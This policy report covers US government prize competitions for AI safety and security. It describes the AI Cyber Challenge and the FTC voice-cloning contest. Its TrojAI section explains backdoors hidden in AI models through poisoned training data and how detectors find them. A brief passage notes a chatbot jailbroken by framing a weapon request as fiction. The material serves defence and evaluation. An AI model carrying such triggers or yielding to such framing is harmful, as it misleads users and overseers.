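# Government prize challenges for AI safety and security: what has been proposed since 2023 and what came of it

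## How a US federal prize competition works

Governments have long offered prizes for inventions. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food for its armies, and in 1809 it paid Nicolas François Appert, whose method of heating food in sealed, airtight jars became the basis of modern canning. Since 2023, legislators, agencies and policy institutes have proposed similar prizes for artificial intelligence (AI) and software. These would reward people who make AI models harder to trick, work out how a model reaches its answers, or find and repair software flaws that hackers exploit. Some of the proposals are bills in the US Congress, some are agency plans, and some come from other governments.

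Appert's story comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress. The report distinguishes inducement prizes, which set a goal nobody has reached yet, from recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which honour past achievements. Almost all the AI proposals are for inducement prizes.

### Prizes, grand challenges and pull funding

A prize competition is a contest in which a sponsor pays for a result that meets published criteria. The General Services Administration (GSA), which helps other federal agencies run contests, explains how this differs from a grant in its guide *Prize competitions*. With a grant or contract, the agency picks an organisation in advance and pays it as the work goes along, whereas in a prize competition it pays only the winners, after they have finished the work.

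A prize is a form of pull funding, meaning money promised in advance for an outcome, whereas a grant pays for effort whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding appeals to sponsors because they lose little money if teams fail, but the losing teams must cover their own costs. Some larger contests ease this burden by awarding prizes at the end of each phase, so that promising teams have some money to live on before the final.

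A grand challenge is a large, publicly stated technical goal. Agencies often pursue one through a prize competition, but they don't have to. Landing a person on the Moon was a grand challenge, and NASA pursued it with contracts.

### What the prizes would reward

Four terms recur in the proposals, and they differ a good deal in how easily a judge could score them.

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI model resists inputs designed to make it fail or produce harmful output. A vision system might read thousands of ordinary stop signs correctly but misread one with a few stickers on it. A chatbot that refuses to give instructions for a weapon might give them when the request is framed as a scene from a novel. Organisers can score robustness by counting the attacks that succeed, though a defence that stops current attacks may well fail against new ones within a year.

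Interpretability is how accurately people can understand how an AI model arrives at its outputs. A modern model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no programmer wrote the rules it follows. Interpretability is probably harder to judge in a contest than robustness, because an explanation can be easy to follow without matching what the model computed.

AI assurance means testing and evidence that justify confidence that an AI system behaves as required. It is roughly equivalent to the test results an aircraft maker produces before its plane carries passengers. A prize for assurance might go to a better test or auditing method rather than a new model.

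Secure software has few flaws that attackers can exploit, and its makers can quickly fix any that turn up. It need not contain AI, but AI is often used to repair it, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, which the defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025.

### Running a contest under section 24

The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gave every federal agency outside the legislative branch a general power to run prize competitions. The power is in section 24 of an older law, the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, so it is called section 24 authority. Congress amended it in 2017. The rules below come from the current text, *Prize competitions* (15 U.S.C. 3719).

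A federal agency's prize competition must have the potential to advance the agency's mission, and the head of the agency must consult widely, inside and outside government, when choosing the topic. The statute allows a "point solution prize" for a particular, well-defined problem, such as building a filter that stops people from tricking chatbots into giving out dangerous instructions. It also allows contests that draw attention to neglected ideas or teach entrants new skills, and any other type that the agency head considers suitable.

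Next, the agency must advertise the contest and publish a notice on a public government website. The notice gives the subject, who is eligible, how to register, the size of the purse and the criteria judges will use to pick a winner. For the filter, the criterion might be the share of a secret set of attacks that it blocks. The agency can't announce the contest until it has the whole purse covered, either by money Congress has appropriated or by a written commitment from a private, state, territorial, local or tribal source. It may later increase the purse under the same conditions.

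For years agencies usually posted these notices on Challenge.gov, a GSA website. The site closed on March 30, 2026, according to a copy of the closure notice kept by Granted AI, a grant-search service. Agencies' legal power to run prize competitions did not change, but they now have to provide their own entry process. The government's general website, USA.gov, lists active contests and points to an archive of older ones in *Other challenges from the federal government*.

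To win, a company must be incorporated and have its primary place of business in the United States, and an individual must be a citizen or permanent resident, whether entering alone or in a group. Federal bodies can't win, and neither can federal employees acting within the scope of their jobs. A London start-up therefore couldn't collect the cash for the filter, nor could a doctoral student in California who entered in person on a student visa. This is a drawback in a field with so many researchers from abroad. Entrants may use federal laboratories or consult federal staff if everyone in the contest has the same chance to do so.

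The agency then appoints one or more qualified judges, who may come from the private sector. A judge may not have a personal or financial interest in any entrant, work for one, or have family or financial ties to an individual who has registered. Agencies must write guidelines to keep panels balanced and their work transparent, although the panels are exempt from the general federal law on advisory committees. In an AI contest, the conflict rule could exclude many of the people best able to judge a defence for a large model, because they work at the companies that build such models and cannot serve once their employer registers.

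Entrants carry most of the legal risk. They must waive claims against the government for injury or loss, except for wilful misconduct, and either hold liability insurance or show that they could pay for damage. The agency can drop the insurance requirement, which matters for small teams. It can't make entrants waive claims against it for the unauthorised use or disclosure of their intellectual property, trade secrets or confidential business information.

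The government gains no interest in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent, though it may negotiate a licence. In principle, the agency could pay $1 million for the filter and have no right to install it. An agency that wants to use the winning entry therefore has good reason to settle the licence early.

An agency may have a company, a nonprofit, or a state or local government run the contest. It may also request and accept contributions to the prize money or running costs from companies, nonprofits, other federal agencies, and state, local and tribal governments, but it may not give donors any special consideration in return. An AI company could therefore help fund a contest on AI safety, and the same ban on conflicts of interest would apply to the judges.

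The head of the agency must approve any contest that awards more than $1 million. For a prize above $50 million, the agency must send written notice to the Senate's commerce committee and the House's science committee and then wait 30 days, but the rule doesn't require the committees' approval.

Agencies can also run prize competitions under laws other than section 24. Congress gave DARPA its own prize authority in 1999, and in 2007 it let the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, use donated money for prizes in basic research. Agencies reported 199 active competitions in fiscal year 2022, only 84 of them under section 24, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Implementation of Federal Prize and Citizen Science Authority* (2024).

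### Why a prize can exist without any money

Every agency already has the power to run contests, so a bill that creates a new AI prize mostly tells an agency to use that power. The agency may still lack money to pay winners because of how Congress handles spending.

An authorization is a provision of law that defines what the government may do, such as setting up a programme. An appropriation is a provision that lets an agency commit and spend money from the Treasury. Congress normally passes the two in separate acts. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that this separation comes from House and Senate rules, not from the Constitution, which requires only that spending follow an appropriation made by law.

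Authorizing bills often name a sum. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* describes such a sum, or the phrase "such sums as are necessary", as guidance to the committee about a suitable level of funding. Congress can later provide less, or nothing. Saturno points out that this is true even when a bill authorizes "not less than" some amount. Congress can also fund a programme whose authorizing bill doesn't mention money.

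The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) would order NSF to set up an AI prize programme under section 24, with prizes generally of at least $1 million per winner. The bill authorizes no specific sum. If Congress passed it and did nothing else, NSF would have a legal duty to create the programme within 12 months, but section 24 forbids announcing a contest before its prize money is funded. NSF would need donors, or existing money that it could lawfully use for this purpose, because an agency can't simply shift funds that Congress gave it for something else. Without either, NSF would still have the duty but couldn't announce a contest.

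Most bills never get as far as this problem. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to a committee, whose chair decides which bills get attention. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in detail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The committee may hold a hearing on a chosen bill, where witnesses discuss its merits. The most important step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber with a recommendation. An amendment can replace the entire text, so a prize bill may leave committee with the same number but different contents.

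The House and Senate must then pass identical text. The Senate usually needs three-fifths of its members to end debate, unless senators agree to move faster. Finally, the bill goes to the President, who can sign or veto it.

All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. A bill that hasn't become law by then expires (Library of Congress, 2020), and its sponsors have to introduce a new one and start over. The senators behind the AI Grand Challenges Act have already done this once, having announced a bill of the same name in 2024, during the previous Congress.

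The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, so in early December 2026 every pending prize bill had about a month left to pass. Any meeting between the November election and the end of the Congress is a "lame duck" session, as defined in the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024* (2026).

### How much agencies have offered

Advocates of federal AI prizes still cite figures from *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Crawford and Wulkan went through the Challenge.gov archive and found 814 competitions from 2010 to 2020, offering about $243 million in total, or roughly $300,000 each on average. That was about 0.02% of the roughly $1.3 trillion the federal government spent on research and development over the same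 period. Only 71 of the competitions were about AI, and they offered $21 million in total.

These numbers are rough. The archive lacks contests that agencies listed elsewhere, and prize totals exclude the cost of staff, venues and equipment. For its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that defended software without human help, DARPA spent about $9 million on prizes, in addition to paying for a stage in Las Vegas and a purpose-built computer network. Nearly 60% of the money in the archive came in the last three years, so the eleven-year average understates recent annual totals.

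The surge in prize competitions continued. *Celebrating Record Years in Prize Competitions and Citizen Science* (Kempe, 2024) summarised what agencies reported to the White House for fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and Challenge.gov's *FY23 Year In Review* gave its own count for fiscal 2023.

| Period | Competitions | Total purse | Average purse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 814 | $243 million | $300,000 | Crawford and Wulkan |
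| Fiscal 2021 and 2022 | 251 | $194 million | $774,000 | Kempe |
| Fiscal 2023 | 136 | $173 million | $1.27 million | *FY23 Year In Review* |

The rows come from different datasets, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain, but the upward trend is fairly clear. A few very large contests raise the recent averages. In fiscal 2023 the largest prize was $22 million and the median was $200,000, so a $1 million prize would be five times the median.

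It is much less clear whether the money was well spent. Crawford and Wulkan call prizes an underused tool and recommend more of them on AI safety, security and explainability. They argue mainly that the sponsor typically pays only for success and can therefore set ambitious goals. But the Congressional Research Service found in 2020 that there was limited information on whether federal prizes spur innovation, let alone whether they do so better than grants. Prizes' small share of the research budget shows there is room for more of them, but not that more would help. CSET's later article, *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*, goes further and suggests that contests rarely fail. Its reason is that a contest without a winner still sets a benchmark for the field, though it's hard to see what would count as a failure by that standard.

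In the most recent count, from the same article, CSET classed 27 of 129 federal competitions in 2024 as concerning AI or cybersecurity. These had $36.1 million in prizes, compared with $5.8 million for 17 competitions in 2020. The sixfold rise in prize money may be partly due to a change in what was counted, because the 2020 figures match the earlier study's total for AI alone. The Defense Department sponsored 19 of the 27 competitions in 2024 and provided about nine-tenths of the money.

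## Prize challenges that US agencies ran or Congress enacted

On August 9, 2023, the White House launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA led the contest, which offered up to $20 million in prizes. It is the closest US government precedent for the AI prizes now before Congress. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to lend expertise and technology, according to Defense Daily's *White House Launches AI Cyber Competition To Protect Critical Software*.

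The contest was about open-source software, meaning code that anyone may read, use and change. Banks, utilities and hospitals depend on it, but it is often maintained by only a few volunteers, who have little time to look for flaws. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), DARPA's counterpart for medicine, joined as a partner because hospitals use the software. The contractor Kudu Dynamics organised the competition.

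### From 42 teams to seven

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the contest in *SoK*. They had access to the finalists' code and the full scoring database. The group includes members of three finalist teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, so it is not independent of the contest.

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the top seven, $14 million in total, and sent them through to the final a year later.

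The semifinal also exposed a mistake in the rules. A system could get credit for repairing a flaw only if it had first proved that the flaw existed, which put systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them at a disadvantage. For the final, the organisers tested each repair against the proofs from all the teams. They also moved the contest onto OSS-Fuzz, an existing platform for testing open-source software, so that teams needed less work to adapt their systems to each program. The finalists had three unscored practice rounds before the scored round.

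The scored round lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI model use. Teams couldn't intervene once their systems had started, even if a system crashed, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's repair software. The systems had no internet access except to approved AI models and the resources they needed to build their software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper.

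### How the judges scored finding and repairing

The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 real programs, including the network analyser Wireshark and the data transfer tool curl. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past flaws rather than reusing those unchanged, because an AI model might have seen the published fixes during training and remembered them.

Because the organisers knew what they had planted, they could tell what each system had missed as well as what it had found. They could also score finding and repairing separately. In 16 of the scored tasks a system had to search a whole program, and in the other 32 it had to check a recent change to one. It could submit four kinds of work, which Zhang and colleagues list with their points:

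| Submission | What it had to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw | Make the program misbehave, for example by crashing it | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Remove the flaw and keep the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on an alert | Judge whether a warning from another tool was genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Link all the findings that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points roughly follow how much time each submission would save a human developer, or waste if it were wrong. A patch is worth about three times as much as a proof because a developer who receives only a proof still has to write the fix.

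The requirement to keep the program working rules out fixes that remove a flaw by making the program useless. For example, the easiest way to prevent a malicious PDF from crashing a PDF reader is to stop it from opening PDFs at all.

Automated tests catch crude tricks like this one but miss subtler damage, so the organisers also checked patches by hand after the contest. Zhang and colleagues later gave the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using a model from February 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed every automated check, but experts who read them rejected 20, or 38%. A simpler repair agent did worse: 26 of its 57 were rejected. One rejected patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges.

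A prize that relied on automated tests alone would therefore have paid for many bad patches. But checking patches by hand is labor-intensive. In the Claude Code experiment, using the AI model cost about $120 in total, while reviewing the patches took one person a week.

The scoring also rewarded speed and accuracy. Later submissions earned fewer points, losing up to half their value as the deadline approached. A system also lost part of its total for a task if a large share of its submissions were wrong, which discouraged heavy guessing. The loss was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *a*)⁴, where *a* is the share of correct submissions.

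### The results of the August 2025 final

Shortly before the final, DARPA (2025) announced a purse of $8.5 million. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a small New York company, won $3 million, and Theori, a team of researchers from the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that build their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Including the semifinal awards, the total is $23.9 million.

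Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, Trail of Bits 219.4, and Theori 210.7. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions under the accuracy rule, which dropped it to third place and cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws that the systems identified. The systems repaired 80% of the flaws they found. Some early news stories, such as one by CyberScoop, have figures of 77% and 61% because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.

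The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and DARPA counted 11 patches for them. All 11 were for Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six flaws in C programs, according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws across ten projects, 12 of them repaired. By either count, this is the contest's most encouraging result, because the organisers can't have accidentally made these flaws easy to find.

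The average patch took 45 minutes, and the average task cost about $152. DARPA contrasted this with bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison somewhat favours the automated systems, because a bounty pays for a confirmed flaw, while the $152 average includes tasks where a system found nothing. The average also excludes the cost of two years of development.

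### What the planted flaws did not measure

The 86% is a pooled figure for seven systems, so a software maintainer who installs one of them should expect a lower rate. It also doesn't show what share of real flaws such a system would find, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains.

The planted flaws were also not especially hard. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 using only fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks. Claude Code correctly repaired 33, although it was given inputs that triggered the flaws. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking games, and the right repair was to delete them. The study concludes that a system that applied standard techniques reliably throughout the final could have finished in the top three.

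Reliability explained most of the gap between the teams. One task, based on Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped scoring around then, probably because their systems ran out of space. Lacrosse, which finished last with 9.6 points, lost its central scheduling computer to a memory failure. Even Team Atlanta's winning system failed silently on one set of Java tasks. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which team had the best method for finding flaws.

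I don't think this makes the contest a failure, and there are two good replies to the criticism.

A tool that runs for days on large, messy programs is probably worth more to a maintainer than one that solves a few difficult problems and then crashes. AI also helped six of the seven systems each solve between 7 and 16 planted flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, mostly where the input had to follow a complicated format or where a recent change suggested where to look.

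The contest covered only C and Java, and the organisers excluded five projects from scoring because they lacked the small test programs that feed inputs to the software. The contest therefore did not test the writing of such programs, which is a large part of the work in practice. Among the two top teams, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong. That is a much lower error rate than the general coding agents had, but still too high for a maintainer to accept patches without reading them.

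### What became of the tools

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the results, and the rest were due to follow within weeks. By 2026 the finalists' systems were public, but Zhang and colleagues describe serious barriers to using them. The teams built them for large clusters of rented computers, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, whereas a volunteer maintainer needs something cheap that runs on a single machine. Researchers at Georgia Tech have started OSS-CRS, a project to make such systems easier to run and combine.

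General-purpose AI has also improved quickly since the final. Zhang and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in early 2026 showed a striking ability to find and repair flaws. They argue that the contest's methods remain useful because conventional tools can catch AI models' mistakes. That seems right, but better models will probably let developers replace much of the finalists' complex systems with something simpler. The contest's scoring methods and test programs may well stay useful longer than the winning code.

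### TrojAI and hidden triggers in AI models

Organisers can plant flaws in AI models as well as in ordinary software. One such flaw is a trojan, or backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, someone who tampered with a network security model's training data could teach it to ignore any attack that carried a secret marker.

In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect such triggers. NIST, the federal standards agency, ran the tests. Over the life of the programme, its evaluators and their partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

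Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had never seen. Each detector estimated how likely each model was to contain a trojan. One of the main scores was the chance that a detector would rate a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

TrojAI was only partly a prize challenge. IARPA paid selected research teams under contract, and NIST opened a public leaderboard to everyone else. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, IARPA Host Challenge to Detect Trojan Attacks Against AI Systems* described the challenge as open to anyone who could build a detector. Outsiders seem to have competed for a ranking rather than cash, and Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped more of the wider research community would take part. Cash prizes might have helped, though preparing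 a detector for NIST's system also took a fair amount of software engineering.

The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast and works well on small models, but less well on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It takes far more computing, but its performance declined less as models grew. Neither solved the problem for large language models, where the number of possible triggers is enormous. Removing a trojan completely without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem.

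The programme ran into several difficulties that any prize for AI robustness would probably share:

- Teams tuned their detectors to the data in each round, and a detector that worked on image models often failed on language models.
- Clean models sometimes had "natural" trojans, such as a habit of associating cows with grass. A detector that flagged one had found a genuine weakness, but it counted as a false alarm.
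- Large test models are expensive to make. An image round in June 2020 had 1,200 models, whereas a language model round in April 2024 had 24, only 12 of them for testing. With so few, luck can easily affect the ranking.

### The Voice Cloning Challenge

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ran a much smaller contest on voice cloning, which scammers use to imitate a victim's relative or boss on the phone. The FTC ran it under section 24 authority and announced it in November 2023. From January 2 to 12, 2024, entrants could submit an idea for preventing voice cloning, detecting it during a call or identifying it afterwards.

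The FTC judged entries very differently from DARPA. Entrants sent a one-page summary, a description of up to ten pages and an optional short video. FTC staff chose the finalists, and three outside experts picked the winners. *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) sets out the scoring: 50 points for how well the idea would work and how feasible it was, 30 for resilience as technology changes, and 20 for putting the burden on companies instead of consumers. The judges relied on the written submissions and videos, and had no common set of real and cloned voices on which to compare the entries.

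In April 2024 the FTC named four equal winners. Three of them split $35,000, or about $11,700 each:

- OmniSpeech, a Maryland company, proposed software that tells real voices from synthetic ones.
- Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis proposed adding subtle distortions to recordings so that criminals can't clone the voice.
- OriginStory proposed using sensors in phones and other devices to confirm that a human is speaking, and then marking the recording as authentic.

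The fourth winner, Pindrop Security, received no money because it had ten or more people.

At least one of the ideas has reached the market. OmniSpeech released its detector for Zoom video calls and was looking for seed funding in early 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OmniSpeech targets voice deepfake detection market with Zoom integration*. The software shows a red, yellow or green signal for each voice. The $11,700 prize probably deserves little credit for the product, though the publicity may have helped. The launch also doesn't show that the detector works well.

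### Army prizes that lead to contracts

The Army uses prizes partly to find companies for follow-on contracts. In December 2023 it launched xTechScalable AI, a contest for small US businesses with ways to defend AI systems against attack. It offered up to $370,000 in prizes and $8 million in follow-on research contracts (Volkwine, 2024, *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline*). A second round, launched in March 2024, offered up to $603,000 in prizes and the chance to apply for contracts worth up to $2 million each.

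One winner, Protopia AI, develops data protection for generative AI, according to CSET. The contracts are probably the main attraction for companies, since they are worth more than 20 times the first-round prizes. They also let the Army keep developing a winning idea, which a cash prize alone doesn't. Volkwine, who writes for the Army office that runs the contests, gives no figures on how well the winning defences worked.

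### The two provisions in the 2024 defence act

Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to hold an AI prize competition. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024, one of the annual acts that set policy for the armed forces, became law on December 22, 2023. Its AI provisions are in U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023).

Section 1543 required the Secretary of Defense to set up a "Generative AI Detection and Watermark Competition" within 270 days (by September 17, 2024). Detection here means recognising AI-generated content, and watermarking means embedding data in such content to attribute it to AI. Companies, universities and federal agencies could take part. The Pentagon had to brief Congress on its plans within 120 days and on the results every year.

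The section didn't specify a sum. It relied on the Pentagon's prize authority, under which any contest that awards more than $1 million in cash needs approval from the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the U.S. Code. Congress had put the same official in charge of this contest, so approval should have been easy. But the authority for the contest expired on December 31, 2025, and there is no clear public sign that the Pentagon launched it. The Pentagon may have briefed Congress privately, but a prize competition can't do much good if potential entrants don't hear about it.

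Section 1542 dealt with bug bounties for the large AI models that the Pentagon was adopting. It gave the department's chief digital and AI officer 180 days, until June 19, 2024, to develop a programme, if Congress provided money. The section allowed the officer to carry out the programme but explicitly did not require it, so the Pentagon could have complied by developing a programme and never running it.

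The Pentagon did pay for some AI bounties around this time. One ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024, with $24,000 for people who found bias against legally protected groups in open-source chatbots, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). It opened five weeks after the act became law, so officials had probably planned it beforehand.

In a later pilot, more than 200 participants, including medical staff, tested three language models for possible use in military medicine. They reported over 800 potential weaknesses and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. These exercises don't establish that the Pentagon created the lasting programme described in section 1542.

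### The October 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, contained little about prizes for AI safety. It directed the Department of Veterans Affairs to hold two three-month "AI Tech Sprint" competitions on veterans' health care within a year, and NSF to use the results of an earlier US-UK prize challenge on privacy technology to guide its work.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, after the deadline for the health care contests had passed. The revocation didn't stop the AI Cyber Challenge, which predated the order and held its final round seven months later. It also didn't cancel the watermarking competition, because a president can't revoke an act of Congress. The Pentagon still had legal authority to run that contest for more than 11 months.

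## The bill for an AI prize programme at the National Science Foundation

The AI Grand Challenges Act would have the National Science Foundation (NSF) run a series of competitions, with prizes of at least $1 million, on subjects from farming to spaceflight. AI safety is among the permitted subjects, but NSF wouldn't have to offer a prize for it. Members of Congress have introduced five versions of the bill since 2024, and none has become law.

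### Five versions in two years

Senators Cory Booker (D-NJ), Mike Rounds (R-SD) and Martin Heinrich (D-NM) introduced the first version, the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024*, on May 1, 2024. Rounds and Heinrich also belonged to a group of four senators, led by then Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, that was drawing up a plan for AI legislation. The group's roadmap, published two weeks later, recommended funding a series of AI grand challenges. It cited the bill as a model, along with the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have the White House science office draw up a list of priorities.

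Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a Democrat and a Republican from California, followed with the House version, H.R. 9475, on September 6, 2024, according to the bill-tracking site LegiList (*AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024*). They announced it a month later (Ted Lieu's office, *Senate bill to create NSF-awarded AI challenges gets House companion*, 2024). That September, the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills, including one from Lieu and Obernolte that would have created a centre for research on AI reliability (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI bills pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Their prize bill never got past referral to the committee and expired with its Senate counterpart in January 2025.

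Lieu and Obernolte also led a 24-member bipartisan House task force on AI, but its report came out in December 2024, too late to help either bill.

On February 9, 2026, the same five members tried again with S. 3809 in the Senate and H.R. 7434 in the House. On April 27, Lieu and Obernolte included the prize programme as section 221 of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516. That bill combines more than 20 proposals and acts on many of the task force's recommendations, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The task force's report gave the sponsors a second way to get the prize programme through Congress, though it can't be the programme's origin, because the House prize bill came three months before it.

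### How the programme would work

The 2026 U.S. Senate bill requires the NSF director to set up the programme within 12 months of enactment. The director must coordinate this work with the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the President.

The director chooses the problems, which must fall into one or more of 16 categories. Fifteen are fields where AI might be useful: national security, cybersecurity, health, energy, the environment, transport, agriculture, education, manufacturing, space, quantum computing, materials science, supply chains, disaster preparedness and natural resources. The sixteenth is for problems with AI itself.

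When choosing challenges, the director must consult the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and ask the public for ideas. The director may also consult NIST, DARPA, other agencies and the advisory committee, though NSF must work with the committee when setting up the programme. Each challenge must be "ambitious but achievable" and benefit the United States.

Next, NSF publishes a specific problem statement for each challenge, along with targets, success metrics and validation protocols. The bill doesn't define these terms. If, for example, NSF wanted a chatbot that outsiders can't trick into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the problem statement would describe that failure. The success metric might be the share of attacks that the chatbot resists, and the target might be 99%.

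The prize would need a second metric, such as the share of ordinary chemistry questions the chatbot still answers, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would win. DARPA faced the same problem in the AI Cyber Challenge, where a patch could stop an attack by disabling the program. The validation protocol would set out who writes the attacks, how they keep the attacks secret until the judging, and how many times they repeat the test.

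The bill would require NSF to publish most of this on Challenge.gov, which closed seven weeks after the senators introduced it. The April version repeats the requirement, although the site had been closed for four weeks by then, so it seems nobody had checked the text closely for some time. Congress could fix this with a one-line amendment.

The rules on who can win and who can judge repeat those of section 24. NSF would write its own procedures for testing, judging and verifying entries. The bill doesn't require hidden test data or independent testers, both of which were important in earlier contests.

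Each winner gets at least $1 million in cash, and NSF can add non-cash awards. The bill appropriates no money. Its rules on very large prizes and outside contributions closely follow section 24.

The bill requires NSF to send Congress a report on each winning entry and its benefits to the country within 60 days of the award, and to publish a report on the whole programme every two years. Sixty days is too soon to know whether anyone will use the winning entry, and the programme reports don't have to cover what became of past winners. The bill also doesn't require anyone to compare the prizes with grants. There is little evidence on whether federal prizes work, so these omissions are a missed opportunity, though they would be easy to fix.

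The bill also sets no deadline for awarding a prize. NSF could set up the programme on time, publish its challenges and then wait years for a winner, which may be reasonable for a hard problem.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Most of the text is the same in all the versions, including the 16 categories and the minimum prizes. The main differences are these:

| | Senate bill, 2024 | Senate bill, 2026 | Section 221 of H.R. 8516, April 2026 |
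|---|---|---|---|
| NSF sets up the programme in coordination with | A committee of federal agencies | The advisory committee of outside experts | A committee of federal agencies |
| NSF must consult on the choice of challenges | OSTP, NIST, DARPA, other relevant agencies and the advisory committee | OSTP | OSTP, NIST, DARPA, other relevant agencies and the advisory committee |
| Contests with several stages | Not mentioned | Explicitly allowed | Not mentioned |
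| Federal data sets for grand challenges | Not mentioned | OSTP coordinates their publication | Not mentioned |

The change to the consultation rule probably matters most for safety. NIST tested the detectors in TrojAI, and DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, so they know more about judging AI security contests than any other agency in the government. The 2024 version would have required NSF to consult them, while the 2026 Senate bill would make this optional. NSF would probably consult them anyway, and fewer mandatory consultations might get the programme started sooner.

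The sponsors' summary, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) from Cory Booker's office, doesn't reflect the change. It still says the bill instructs NSF to carry out all the consultations, and it leaves out the new provision on data sets. It closely follows the summary of the earlier bill, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024* (2024) from Mike Rounds's office.

Section 221 repeats the 2024 text almost word for word. The main addition is a definition of "nonprofit organization". The return to the older version is strange, because Lieu and Obernolte had introduced the newer standalone bill only eleven weeks earlier. Perhaps their staff assembled the package from older texts.

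The data-set provision is a separate section of the 2026 bill, and H.R. 7434 has it too. It directs OSTP to coordinate science-funding agencies in finding and publishing data for basic scientific problems that AI could help solve. This could be worth more than the prizes. Booker's office cites protein structure prediction as proof of what AI can do for science. The best-known test of those predictions, a regular contest called CASP, depends on structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, rather than on large cash prizes, and entrants train their systems on decades of public data. The provision is about science, though, so it probably wouldn't lead agencies to publish collections of attacks on AI models.

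### How much safety the bill guarantees

The bill does not guarantee a prize for AI safety. It requires NSF to choose challenges from at least one of 16 categories, and the sixteenth covers "robustness, interpretability, explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, content provenance, and bias mitigation". Even if NSF chose that category, it could offer a prize for labelling AI-generated images and none for robustness or interpretability.

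The only challenge the bill requires is on cancer. Within a year of enactment, NSF must set up at least one contest on using AI against one or more of the deadliest cancers, with at least $10 million for each winner. The aim is to increase quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. Because it takes years to find out whether patients live longer, NSF would probably have to score something quicker to measure, such as how accurately a system finds tumours in stored scans.

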